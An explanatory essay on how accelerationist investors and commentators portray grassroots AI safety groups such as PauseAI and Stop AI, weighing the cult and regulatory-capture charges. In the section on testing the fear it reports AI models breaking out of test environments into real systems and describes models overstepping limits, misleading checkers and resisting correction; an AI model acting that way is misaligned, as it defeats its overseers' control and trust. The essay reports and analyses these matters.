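# How accelerationists and tech industry figures portray grassroots AI safety activism

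## The activists and their critics

Grassroots AI safety activism is protest, petitioning and lobbying by ordinary citizens who want governments to pause, stop or strictly regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The groups at its centre fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, from AI systems that people could no longer control. Since 2023, a number of venture capitalists, technology executives and online commentators have attacked people who hold this fear, variously describing them as cult members, unwitting helpers of large companies that want regulation to shield them from competition, or a movement created and funded by a few rich donors. These critics conclude that public alarm should not guide AI policy.

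Much of this criticism is at least as old as the street movement, and critics first aimed it at researchers, donors and AI companies. It may or may not fit volunteers who march and call their legislators. Judging whether it does requires knowing something about both sides.

### The activists

PauseAI is the best known of the groups. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). An open letter from that March inspired its name. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, urged developers to halt work on the most powerful AI for six months. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has local chapters in several countries. The institute has become PauseAI's largest single funder, which could mean that it provides most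 of the budget or a modest share. The size of that share matters for any claim that donors run the movement.

The group wants AI companies to stop training more powerful systems until someone can show that such systems are safe. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, wants an international treaty that would pause training and set binding rules for later development, the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reports in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The French branch expressed the same demand through the route of its march, planned for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, which Boero (2026) describes in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, considers the request modest. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that unlike climate campaigners, his group does not want people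 to stop using energy: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI."

PauseAI US is a separate organisation founded by Holly Elmore, its executive director, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. Her methods are conventional. In April 2026 she was in Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. The group forbids violence and will not break the law.

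That last rule split the movement. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted civil disobedience, and Elmore says she kicked them out. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on building AI smarter than humans, not just a pause. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in December 2025 he was jailed in San Francisco for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Its five current leaders profess strict nonviolence, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Goldman names no major backer for Stop AI or PauseAI US.

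These groups' London protests have grown from almost nothing. Miller recalls that at PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023, he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only people present. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, by CiudadCCS's count. On 21 November the group marched again, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, put the crowd in the hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, while CiudadCCS put it at about a thousand. Either figure is a respectable turnout, though very small for a march in central London.

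American crowds have been smaller, at least in San Francisco, where the companies are based. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to a rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference on 17 September. About two dozen also stood outside OpenAI's office on 20 October, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), although they were part of a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses. Some protesters act more or less alone. On 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

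The nonprofit Irreplaceable, not PauseAI or Stop AI, organised the October walkout. It started in August 2026 under climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, and some of the signs outside OpenAI were about data centres' water use. In London, a similar group, Pull The Plug, and the environmental movement Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Pull The Plug's invitation to that march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its grievances but does not mention extinction. A growing part of the street opposition to AI therefore has little to do with the fear of extinction that the critics mock, and mainly shares with PauseAI a wish for regulation.

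### The critics

*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, published by eNCA, treats Marc Andreessen and David Sacks as the leading accelerationists. Andreessen heads Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. Sacks is an investor who was until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI. The guide describes accelerationists as a group that opposes regulation, has considerable influence in the White House and makes its fortunes from the technology's success. Members of the group attack what they call a well-financed doomsday "cult", and accuse those who warn about AI of being a front for companies that want to crush their rivals through regulation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, makes the narrower complaint that safety rules threaten small companies unable to absorb the cost.

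Their interest is political as well as financial. Andreessen and his allies give large sums to political action committees that fund Republican and Democratic lawmakers who favour AI growth. Anthropic now leads an effort to match that spending. None of this makes the accelerationists' arguments false, but it is relevant because one of those arguments is about who profits from the other side's position.

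Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked at Google, supplies the critics' philosophy. Posting as Beff Jezos, he helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and favors faster technological progress, above all in AI. He has a stake in the outcome because he founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in his newsletter, sets out the movement's principles and argues from physics to politics in a few steps.

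Verdon and his fellow founders argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use energy, and that this process produced life, then intelligence, then large organisations such as firms and states. They see markets as the way a civilisation discovers new sources of energy and new uses for it. They also borrow a theorem from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which they take to say that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. If the same law applies to companies and technologies, a rule that makes them all behave alike will slow their improvement. They add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and will usually misjudge the effects of their actions. They conclude that the best response to a new technology is to let the free market find its uses, which they call "much better than fear-mongering".

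A pause activist would dispute the step about variance. Selection improves a population when bad variants fail and the others survive, but the activist fears a failure that leaves no survivors. The e/acc founders are less troubled by that prospect than most people would be, since they declare no particular allegiance to biology as the vehicle of life and intelligence. Someone who accepts all the physics may still ask why it should determine what people ought to want. A reader commenting beneath the principles makes this point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's death would return useful nutrients to the soil.

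Unlike the other critics, Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes about the street groups directly and, as far as Goldman reports, has no stake in AI. Goldman's article describes her as an independent researcher. She has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years in her newsletter, *AI Panic*. Her main worry is that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence.

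### Five kinds of "doomer"

The critics have two favourite names for their opponents. "Doomer" is a mostly derogatory word for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is e/acc's insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down. A person can fit one description without fitting the other. A researcher may think catastrophe is likely and still work at an AI company, and a campaigner against data centres may want to slow AI without worrying about extinction.

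"Doomer" in particular covers people in very different positions:

- Writers on AI risk. The most prominent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.
- Salaried researchers, in universities or in the companies themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the warnings after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.
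- Donors. Some belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. The Future of Life Institute also plays this part when it funds PauseAI.
- AI companies that warn about AI, above all Anthropic, whose co-founder Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly.
- Street activists, such as the members of PauseAI and Stop AI.

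An accusation that fits one of these groups may not fit another. A company might gain if regulation kept out its competitors, and a researcher's salary might depend on public concern about AI, but a volunteer protester gets neither benefit. Anyone who calls both Callender and Anthropic "doomers" is grouping a hunger striker with the company he is protesting against. The categories do overlap somewhat. Tegmark, for example, is an academic who organised the 2023 letter and heads the institute that gives money to PauseAI.

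The dates suggest that the critics did not originally have grassroots activists in mind. E/acc's principles, written in 2022 before PauseAI existed, contrast the movement with "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in every area). Andreessen published his best-known essay on the subject, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on 6 June 2023, when PauseAI was a few weeks old. He wrote there about believers in "AI risk" in general. He listed activist groups with universities, think tanks and media outlets as employers that pay people to attack AI. That describes paid staff, so he was hardly judging a protest movement that had barely begun. In September 2026, the doomers AFP named in eNCA's guide were still company founders, scientists and Yudkowsky, with no march organisers among them. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide from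 the same month, rejects the picture of two opposing sides altogether.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did not belong to the movement but changed its fortunes. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and added that some people in the field believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The public had reason to listen, because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

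People still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

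Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, Foot reported after the group demonstrated at Downing Street on 15 September. Signing up takes little effort, and the march two months later drew a thousand people at most, so the surge is better evidence of attention than of commitment. The campaigners' headline figure also changed as it spread. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) attributes to an Anthropic researcher a warning of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction "within a decade". Foot gives it as 10% "by the end of the decade", a far shorter time.

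Sceptics quickly suspected marketing, reasoning that a company makes its product seem all-powerful by calling it dangerous. Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt and said he had left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Hubinger's admission would also have been a strange way to promote a company about to sell shares to the public. Miller called the suspicion "totally understandable" and said he wished the danger were a hoax.

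Other critics attacked the protesters. On 21 September, the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), about demonstrations in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. Without using the word, the headline accused the demonstrators of astroturfing, or passing off a paid or centrally directed campaign as a spontaneous one. The summary put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

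## The charge that the movement is a doomsday cult

Andreessen made the best-known version of this charge in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published on its website. "AI risk", he wrote, "has developed into a cult", one that had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors as well as fringe characters. He compared it to Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. The passage is short and heated, but it contains an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

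1. Nobody can test the belief that AI may wipe out humanity, so the belief is unscientific.
2. The people who hold it match the definition of a millenarian movement, one that awaits a total transformation of the world which a devoted group will bring about or survive.
3. They demand extreme measures, up to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war.
4. Cults have a hard time staying clear of violence.
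5. The beliefs of such a group should therefore not determine the law.

Andreessen concedes in the same essay that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He says he would not normally question motives, but does so here because he considers the position so unscientific and extreme. The cult charge therefore depends mostly on the premise about testing. A cult is one possible explanation for why people hold a belief with no evidence behind it, but that explanation is unnecessary if the belief has some evidence.

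### Can anyone test the fear?

Andreessen asks what would falsify the extinction hypothesis and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the usual reply is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right to criticize people who give that reply. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because nobody would survive to record a result that confirmed it.

Waiting to see what happens does not help much either. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone who put the risk at 10% would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving to 2036, while a sceptic who put it at zero would consider survival certain. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of only 10 to 9. It would be strong evidence mainly against people who had predicted near-certain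 doom within the decade.

However, the fear rests on claims about AI behavior that researchers can test. The typical pause activist expects that more capable systems will more often overstep the limits their makers set, mislead the people checking them, or resist correction, and that training will not reliably remove this behavior. The fear would gain support if each new generation of models did these things more often, and lose support if each generation proved easier to control, including when a model had no sign of being tested, or if engineers found a dependable way to check a model's aims by examining its internal workings.

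The break-outs from testing environments that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026 are evidence of this kind. Andreessen's essay had described AI as "controlled by people" and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The break-outs show that software can act outside the bounds its makers intended without being alive or wishing anyone harm, which is all the activists' argument requires at this step. They do not show that any model wanted something for itself, because a system carelessly pursuing an assigned task in a badly sealed test could have behaved the same way. Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan yet for controlling much more capable systems bears on another step, whether a remedy is available.

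So the belief can be tested, though only indirectly. Andreessen's question about danger signs is still a fair one to put to PauseAI, because a group that wants training to stop until someone can show that it is safe should be able to say what evidence would be enough.

### The millenarian template

Andreessen took his definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and added his own glosses in square brackets. The glosses do a lot of the work.

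The definition starts with belief in "a coming fundamental transformation of society", which he takes to mean the arrival of AI, and he gives the result as "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world". Pause activists do believe in such a transformation, but so does Andreessen, who thinks AI is quite possibly the most important and best thing civilisation has ever made. Those results together cover nearly everybody who thinks AI matters.

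In the next clause, believers hold that only dramatic events can "change the world", which Andreessen glosses as "prevent AI". This reverses the definition, because millenarians look forward to the transformation, or at least to what follows it, whereas pause activists are trying to stop it.

According to the definition, "a group of the devout and dedicated" will bring about the change or survive it. Andreessen inserts nothing into this part of the definition, and it is hard to see what he could have added. An activist who expects extinction expects to die along with everyone else, and joining PauseAI doesn't improve a member's own chance of survival over anyone else's. Some activists surely hope their campaign will bring about a treaty, but governments would have to sign it, and non-members would benefit just as much.

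Finally, the disaster gives way to a purified world that rewards the believers. Andreessen identifies that world with "AI bans" and the reward with others admitting that the believers were right. But a world in which AI companies had paused training would look much like the present one, and anyone who has issued a warning would enjoy hearing others admit it was right.

Applying the same four elements to other groups gives a better idea of what the template can detect.

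| Element | Heaven's Gate | Cold War anti-nuclear campaigners | E/acc | Pause activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A total transformation is coming | Yes: the Earth will be wiped clean | Yes: nuclear war may end civilisation | Yes: intelligence will spread to the stars | Yes: AI may end humanity |
| Only dramatic events will do | Yes: members must leave their bodies | Partly: governments must disarm | Partly: growth must not slow | Partly: governments must halt training |
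| A devoted group brings it about or survives it | Yes: members alone survive | No | Partly: builders of AI bring it about | No |
| A new world rewards the believers | Yes: life on a higher plane | No | Yes: a cosmic civilisation | No |

Heaven's Gate meets every criterion for a doomsday cult. In 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves in California because they thought a spacecraft would carry them to a higher existence. Pause activists match only partly, as do anti-nuclear campaigners, and climate campaigners who warn of collapse would too. Nuclear weapons could have ended civilisation, so a partial match is little help in judging whether a danger is real.

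E/acc fits the charge better than any of these campaigns. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Verdon regards it as a "meta-religion" and has written that "Acceleration or death are the only two options". Rohan Pandey, an engineer who organised an e/acc gathering, told Dodds that the role of AI's builders follows from "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". One businessman has called e/acc "a cult". But it has no formal membership, its supporters disagree freely, and some dismiss its cosmic claims. Nick Davidov, an investor who supports e/acc, simply thinks progress creates the means to repair the damage it does.

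The template therefore identifies a kind of story about the future. It leaves out what made Heaven's Gate dangerous, such as members' obedience to a leader, their separation from their families and the difficulty of leaving. To find out whether PauseAI is a cult, one would have to look at how it treats its members.

### Airstrikes on data centres

Andreessen does not name the people who want airstrikes, but he almost certainly had Yudkowsky in mind. In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky argued that governments should agree to shut down the large computing clusters used for training AI, with no exception for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

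Andreessen is right that Yudkowsky's article includes airstrikes, but Yudkowsky was proposing that states use force to uphold an agreement, not inviting private citizens to attack anybody. Israel used force in a similar way, though without an agreement, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The phrase "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", which Andreessen inserted into the Wikipedia definition, also goes beyond the article. Yudkowsky accepted a risk of nuclear war but did not propose firing nuclear weapons at computers. Perkins, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, made the same mistake when he accused Yudkowsky of calling for "literal nuclear strikes".

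Even with this distinction, Yudkowsky's policy is open to serious objections. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that killed millions, and an agreement among some states does not obviously entitle them to bomb a state that never joined. Activists who want a treaty should expect to hear these objections, because any treaty needs some means of enforcement. But they are ordinary objections to a foreign policy, and they do not show that its supporters belong to a cult.

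### Where the belief came from

The best evidence for Andreessen's charge concerns the rationalists, an internet subculture that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the blog LessWrong. Many people in AI safety come from this subculture. Duncan, a software engineer, describes a ceremony in December 2025 where nearly 500 people in a Berkeley music hall contemplated the possible end of humanity. A choir of 28 sang as the chandeliers went dark one by one, and the organiser, who has described his role as that of a "village priest", told the room he didn't think "we're gonna make it".

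The sad concert in December is fairly harmless, but Duncan also reports much more serious things, including psychological workshops that former participants describe as coercive and a splinter sect linked to six deaths. Still, he describes the rationalists as a social scene of friends, funders and lovers rather than a secret society. His evidence is about that scene, and a volunteer who joined PauseAI after reading Coxon's posts may never have heard of it. Rationalists also disagree with one another about AI. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, calls rationalism a millenarian movement awaiting a "Machine God", but says some rationalists want to speed AI up while others expect it to end the world.

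AI could be dangerous even if every early believer had belonged to a cult. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, rather than the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy. Adelstein, a defender of effective altruism, made a similar point to Fortune (2025) when he said that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously is no argument against it. His reply to the cult accusation was weaker. He said he would like to see the cult "dedicated to doing altruism effectively", but a group can do good works and still mistreat its members.

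The social origins of a belief do matter in one respect, because agreement counts for more when people reach it separately. If the same three friends persuaded a thousand people, the thousand add little to what the three knew. Hinton had spent his career building AI, not writing on LessWrong, when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. His estimate is an informed guess, but cult membership does not explain it.

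The belief that AI might destroy humanity has spread far beyond any subculture. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll is good evidence that people can hold this belief without joining a group, though it is weak evidence that the belief is true, because most of them have no special knowledge of the subject.

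### How the charge spread

Later versions of the charge have mostly targeted effective altruism. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to that movement, fired Altman, who was reinstated a few days later. E/acc supporters blamed doomers for the firing. "This was always their plan", Verdon wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." Dodds reports that by early 2024 Verdon had repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult".

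That phrase did not refer to people who march. Verdon came somewhat closer to them when he attacked a one-month residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. According to Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, he wrote, "The Doomers are creating UGC psyop factories" (UGC is user-generated content), and called this "evil". Andreessen, commenting on the same residency, divided the doomers into an "inner party", which he called a "Berkeley lifestyle grift", and an "outer party" of "young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". Volunteers, if they fit this scheme at all, belong to the outer party, as victims of the cult rather than its leaders.

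At the end of May 2025, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts published an episode called *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. Sacks's own signature phrase, "Doomer Industrial Complex", has more to do with money and lobbying than with faith. He was using it by November 2025 and was still using it in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration took up the attack that month. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology" lay behind the push for AI safety and called it "pretty dystopian". On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a hoax".

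Use of the cult label also surged that month. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted those from several dozen hostile accounts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and all nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing such attacks, so his count shows when use of the label rose but not how common it is among critics in general.

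Meanwhile, other writers were applying the word "cult" to the AI industry. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" whose billionaire believers expect to create all-knowing machines and merge their minds with them. She counts effective altruism and rationalism among its sources, so her cult includes some of the doomers as well as their accusers. Her version has one advantage over Andreessen's, because her believers do look forward to the transformation. Otherwise it has the same weakness, since strange beliefs about the future do not by themselves make a cult.

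### Two cases of alleged violence

In 2023, Andreessen's premise about violence looked like guilt by association. Since then, police have dealt with two men who had associated with pause activists, though in very different roles.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. People who called the police said that Sam Kirchner, the 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April 2026. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 after "provocative statements regarding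 violence".

In the other case, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026, setting a gate alight. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the same man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he was carrying kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction". In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example".

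Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages in total, held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, he received a firm yes and stopped posting.

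Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home with possessing an unregistered firearm and destroying property with explosives. The state charges include attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime, at best". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing on 8 July. No court had tried the allegations at that stage.

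### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Two days after the firebombing, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that doomers should look hard at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Weiss-Blatt makes a more careful argument. She agrees that Elmore has never advocated violence, but says that Elmore keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicals without anyone telling them to. She thinks activists should have heeded the Kirchner episode as a warning.

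The website Dossier makes a philosophical version of this charge. Many people in AI safety are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and utilitarianism seems to permit more extreme responses as the harm at stake grows. If petitions fail and the companies keep building, it could seem to justify going further. A utilitarian can reasonably reply that burning one executive's gate leaves every AI company running and discredits the people trying to win a treaty, so violence fails even when judged by its consequences. Perkins, who predicted attacks like this one, also expected them to discredit AI safety. But a desperate 20-year-old may get that calculation wrong, so a flat ban on violence, which PauseAI has, is safer.

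The activists deny responsibility and argue that groups like theirs make violence less likely. Elmore told Goldman that the suspect had used a public, global server separate from her organisation's channels, and that he never got further towards joining. PauseAI warns in its statement that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, wants to "give people something other than violence to do".

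Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly supports the activists. He distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology by force from those that want a pause or regulation, and thinks it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the second kind. He says the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, so he recommends engaging with today's groups instead of dismissing them.

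Moreno-Gama's case fits both theories. He had absorbed the language of extinction, as Weiss-Blatt fears, and by PauseAI's account he had taken no part in the peaceful activity that might have restrained him. Kirchner's case is harder for the activists to explain. He had a cause, companions and regular protests to attend, and if the allegations are true, he still turned against nonviolence. Yet his group held to nonviolence and broke with him, the opposite of what one would expect from a cult with a violent creed. Two cases are too few to show whether joining such a group makes a frightened person more or less dangerous.

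Violence over AI also has motives other than fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

Weiss-Blatt's argument is still a good reason for activists to watch how they talk to anxious young people. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks it is wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack but wants it to work actively to prevent radicalisation. Altman and other executives would have the same duty, since they have also warned that AI could end in disaster. A true warning can push an unstable listener towards violence as easily as a false one, so the risk of violence is not evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

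## The charge that activists help large companies capture regulation

Critics who make the second charge can accept that activists may be sincere, sane and even correct about the danger. They argue that activists do harm anyway, because large AI companies will use the public alarm to obtain rules that keep out smaller competitors. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. The charge is harder to dismiss than comparisons with Heaven's Gate because activists can't refute it by showing that they mean well.

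### Baptists and bootleggers

The idea comes from Bruce Yandle, an American economist who studied rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. At first he assumed regulators needed lessons in supply and demand. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed rules and found many regulators understood economics quite well. More surprisingly, some people in the affected industries feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

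Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because the closures remove their legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, since a rule that closes every shop is easy to administer. Yandle thought the pattern was very old. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to meet the London standard.

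In this model the two groups don't have to meet or like each other, and the bootleggers don't have to write the law. They don't always succeed either. Yandle ended by observing that the saloon was still there, usually on Sundays too. His later article *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen applied the model to AI in his 2023 essay for a16z. His Baptists are the people who believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a small group of approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen says the believers supply the moral case for a law while the executives shape its details to suit themselves, and that this happens "even when the Baptists are right".

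Andreessen is more pessimistic than Yandle, who argued that both the Baptists and the bootleggers gain from the law. Andreessen says the bootleggers "win" and the Baptists are left wondering where their reform went wrong.

The argument is about the effects of activism and does not settle whether AI is dangerous. If it is, a rule that enriched OpenAI and Anthropic might still be worth having, as long as it reduced the danger. A fire code can prevent fires even if large builders lobbied for it. To conclude that activists should stop, Andreessen must also hold that captured rules fail to protect the public or do harm that outweighs the protection.

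He also claims that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. This stretches Yandle's term, which describes someone who profits when the law passes. A salaried critic of AI might lose his funding if a law solved the problem. Such a critic does have a reason to exaggerate, and readers can fairly allow for it, as they can for an AI investor who says the technology is safe. The point could apply to PauseAI's paid staff, but not to its volunteers.

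### Verdon's version

Verdon worries more about tyranny than about profits. In a December 2023 interview (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he suggested that doomerism was "maybe instrumental" to regulatory capture. He thinks frightened people will accept heavy regulation, the leading companies will write it, and those companies and the government will then grow too close. This could produce a "government backed AI cartel" with a monopoly on the technology. He considers this concentration of power one of the biggest existential risks, and much more likely than the scenarios doomers describe.

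Verdon's reasoning draws on quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts so that a single fault does not destroy the information. He argues that a society in which a few people control AI lacks this protection, because anyone who corrupts those few controls everything. He would rather rely on open-source AI, competition and legal liability for whoever deploys a harmful system. He expects customers to demand reliable products and outside auditors to appear without a government order.

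Fridman objected that slowing AI down and speeding it up could each either centralise power or spread it. Verdon's own examples support this objection. He complained that a couple of OpenAI board members had nearly brought the company down, and that AI depends on Nvidia for chips, on one main factory operator in Taiwan and on a single maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. No AI safety law created any of those bottlenecks. A free market hasn't prevented concentration so far, though Verdon may be right that a bad law would make it worse.

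### Did Dodd-Frank help the biggest banks?

Andreessen's evidence that bootleggers win is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". According to Andreessen, those banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger".

Treasury News Network cites figures showing that the six largest American banks held $9.6 trillion in assets, up 37% in five years. But some of the big banks' growth came before the law. In 2008, for example, JPMorgan Chase took over both Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual.

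Community banks lost market share twice as fast after the Dodd-Frank Act as before it, according to research by Marshall Lux and Robert Greene described in Reason's *New study finds that Dodd-Frank has promoted industry consolidation* (2015). Many of the new rules applied regardless of a bank's size, so compliance was a greater burden for small banks. Lux said that the act had created a "too-small-to-succeed problem", according to the Washington Examiner's *Dodd-Frank bank regs fall heavier on small banks than big ones*. The timing fits Andreessen's account, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effects from those of other conditions in those years, such as very low interest rates.

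Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, inferred the burden of regulation from banks' behavior. Dodd-Frank imposes extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and used to impose further duties above $50 billion. Some banks shrank to stay just under these thresholds, and the researchers used the size of the resulting cluster to infer how much banks would give up to escape the rules. They estimated that the duties cost the equivalent of a 0.41% tax on annual profits at the first threshold and another 0.11% at the second. A bank with $50 billion in assets would pay about $4.2 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, perhaps because they were lobbying for relief.

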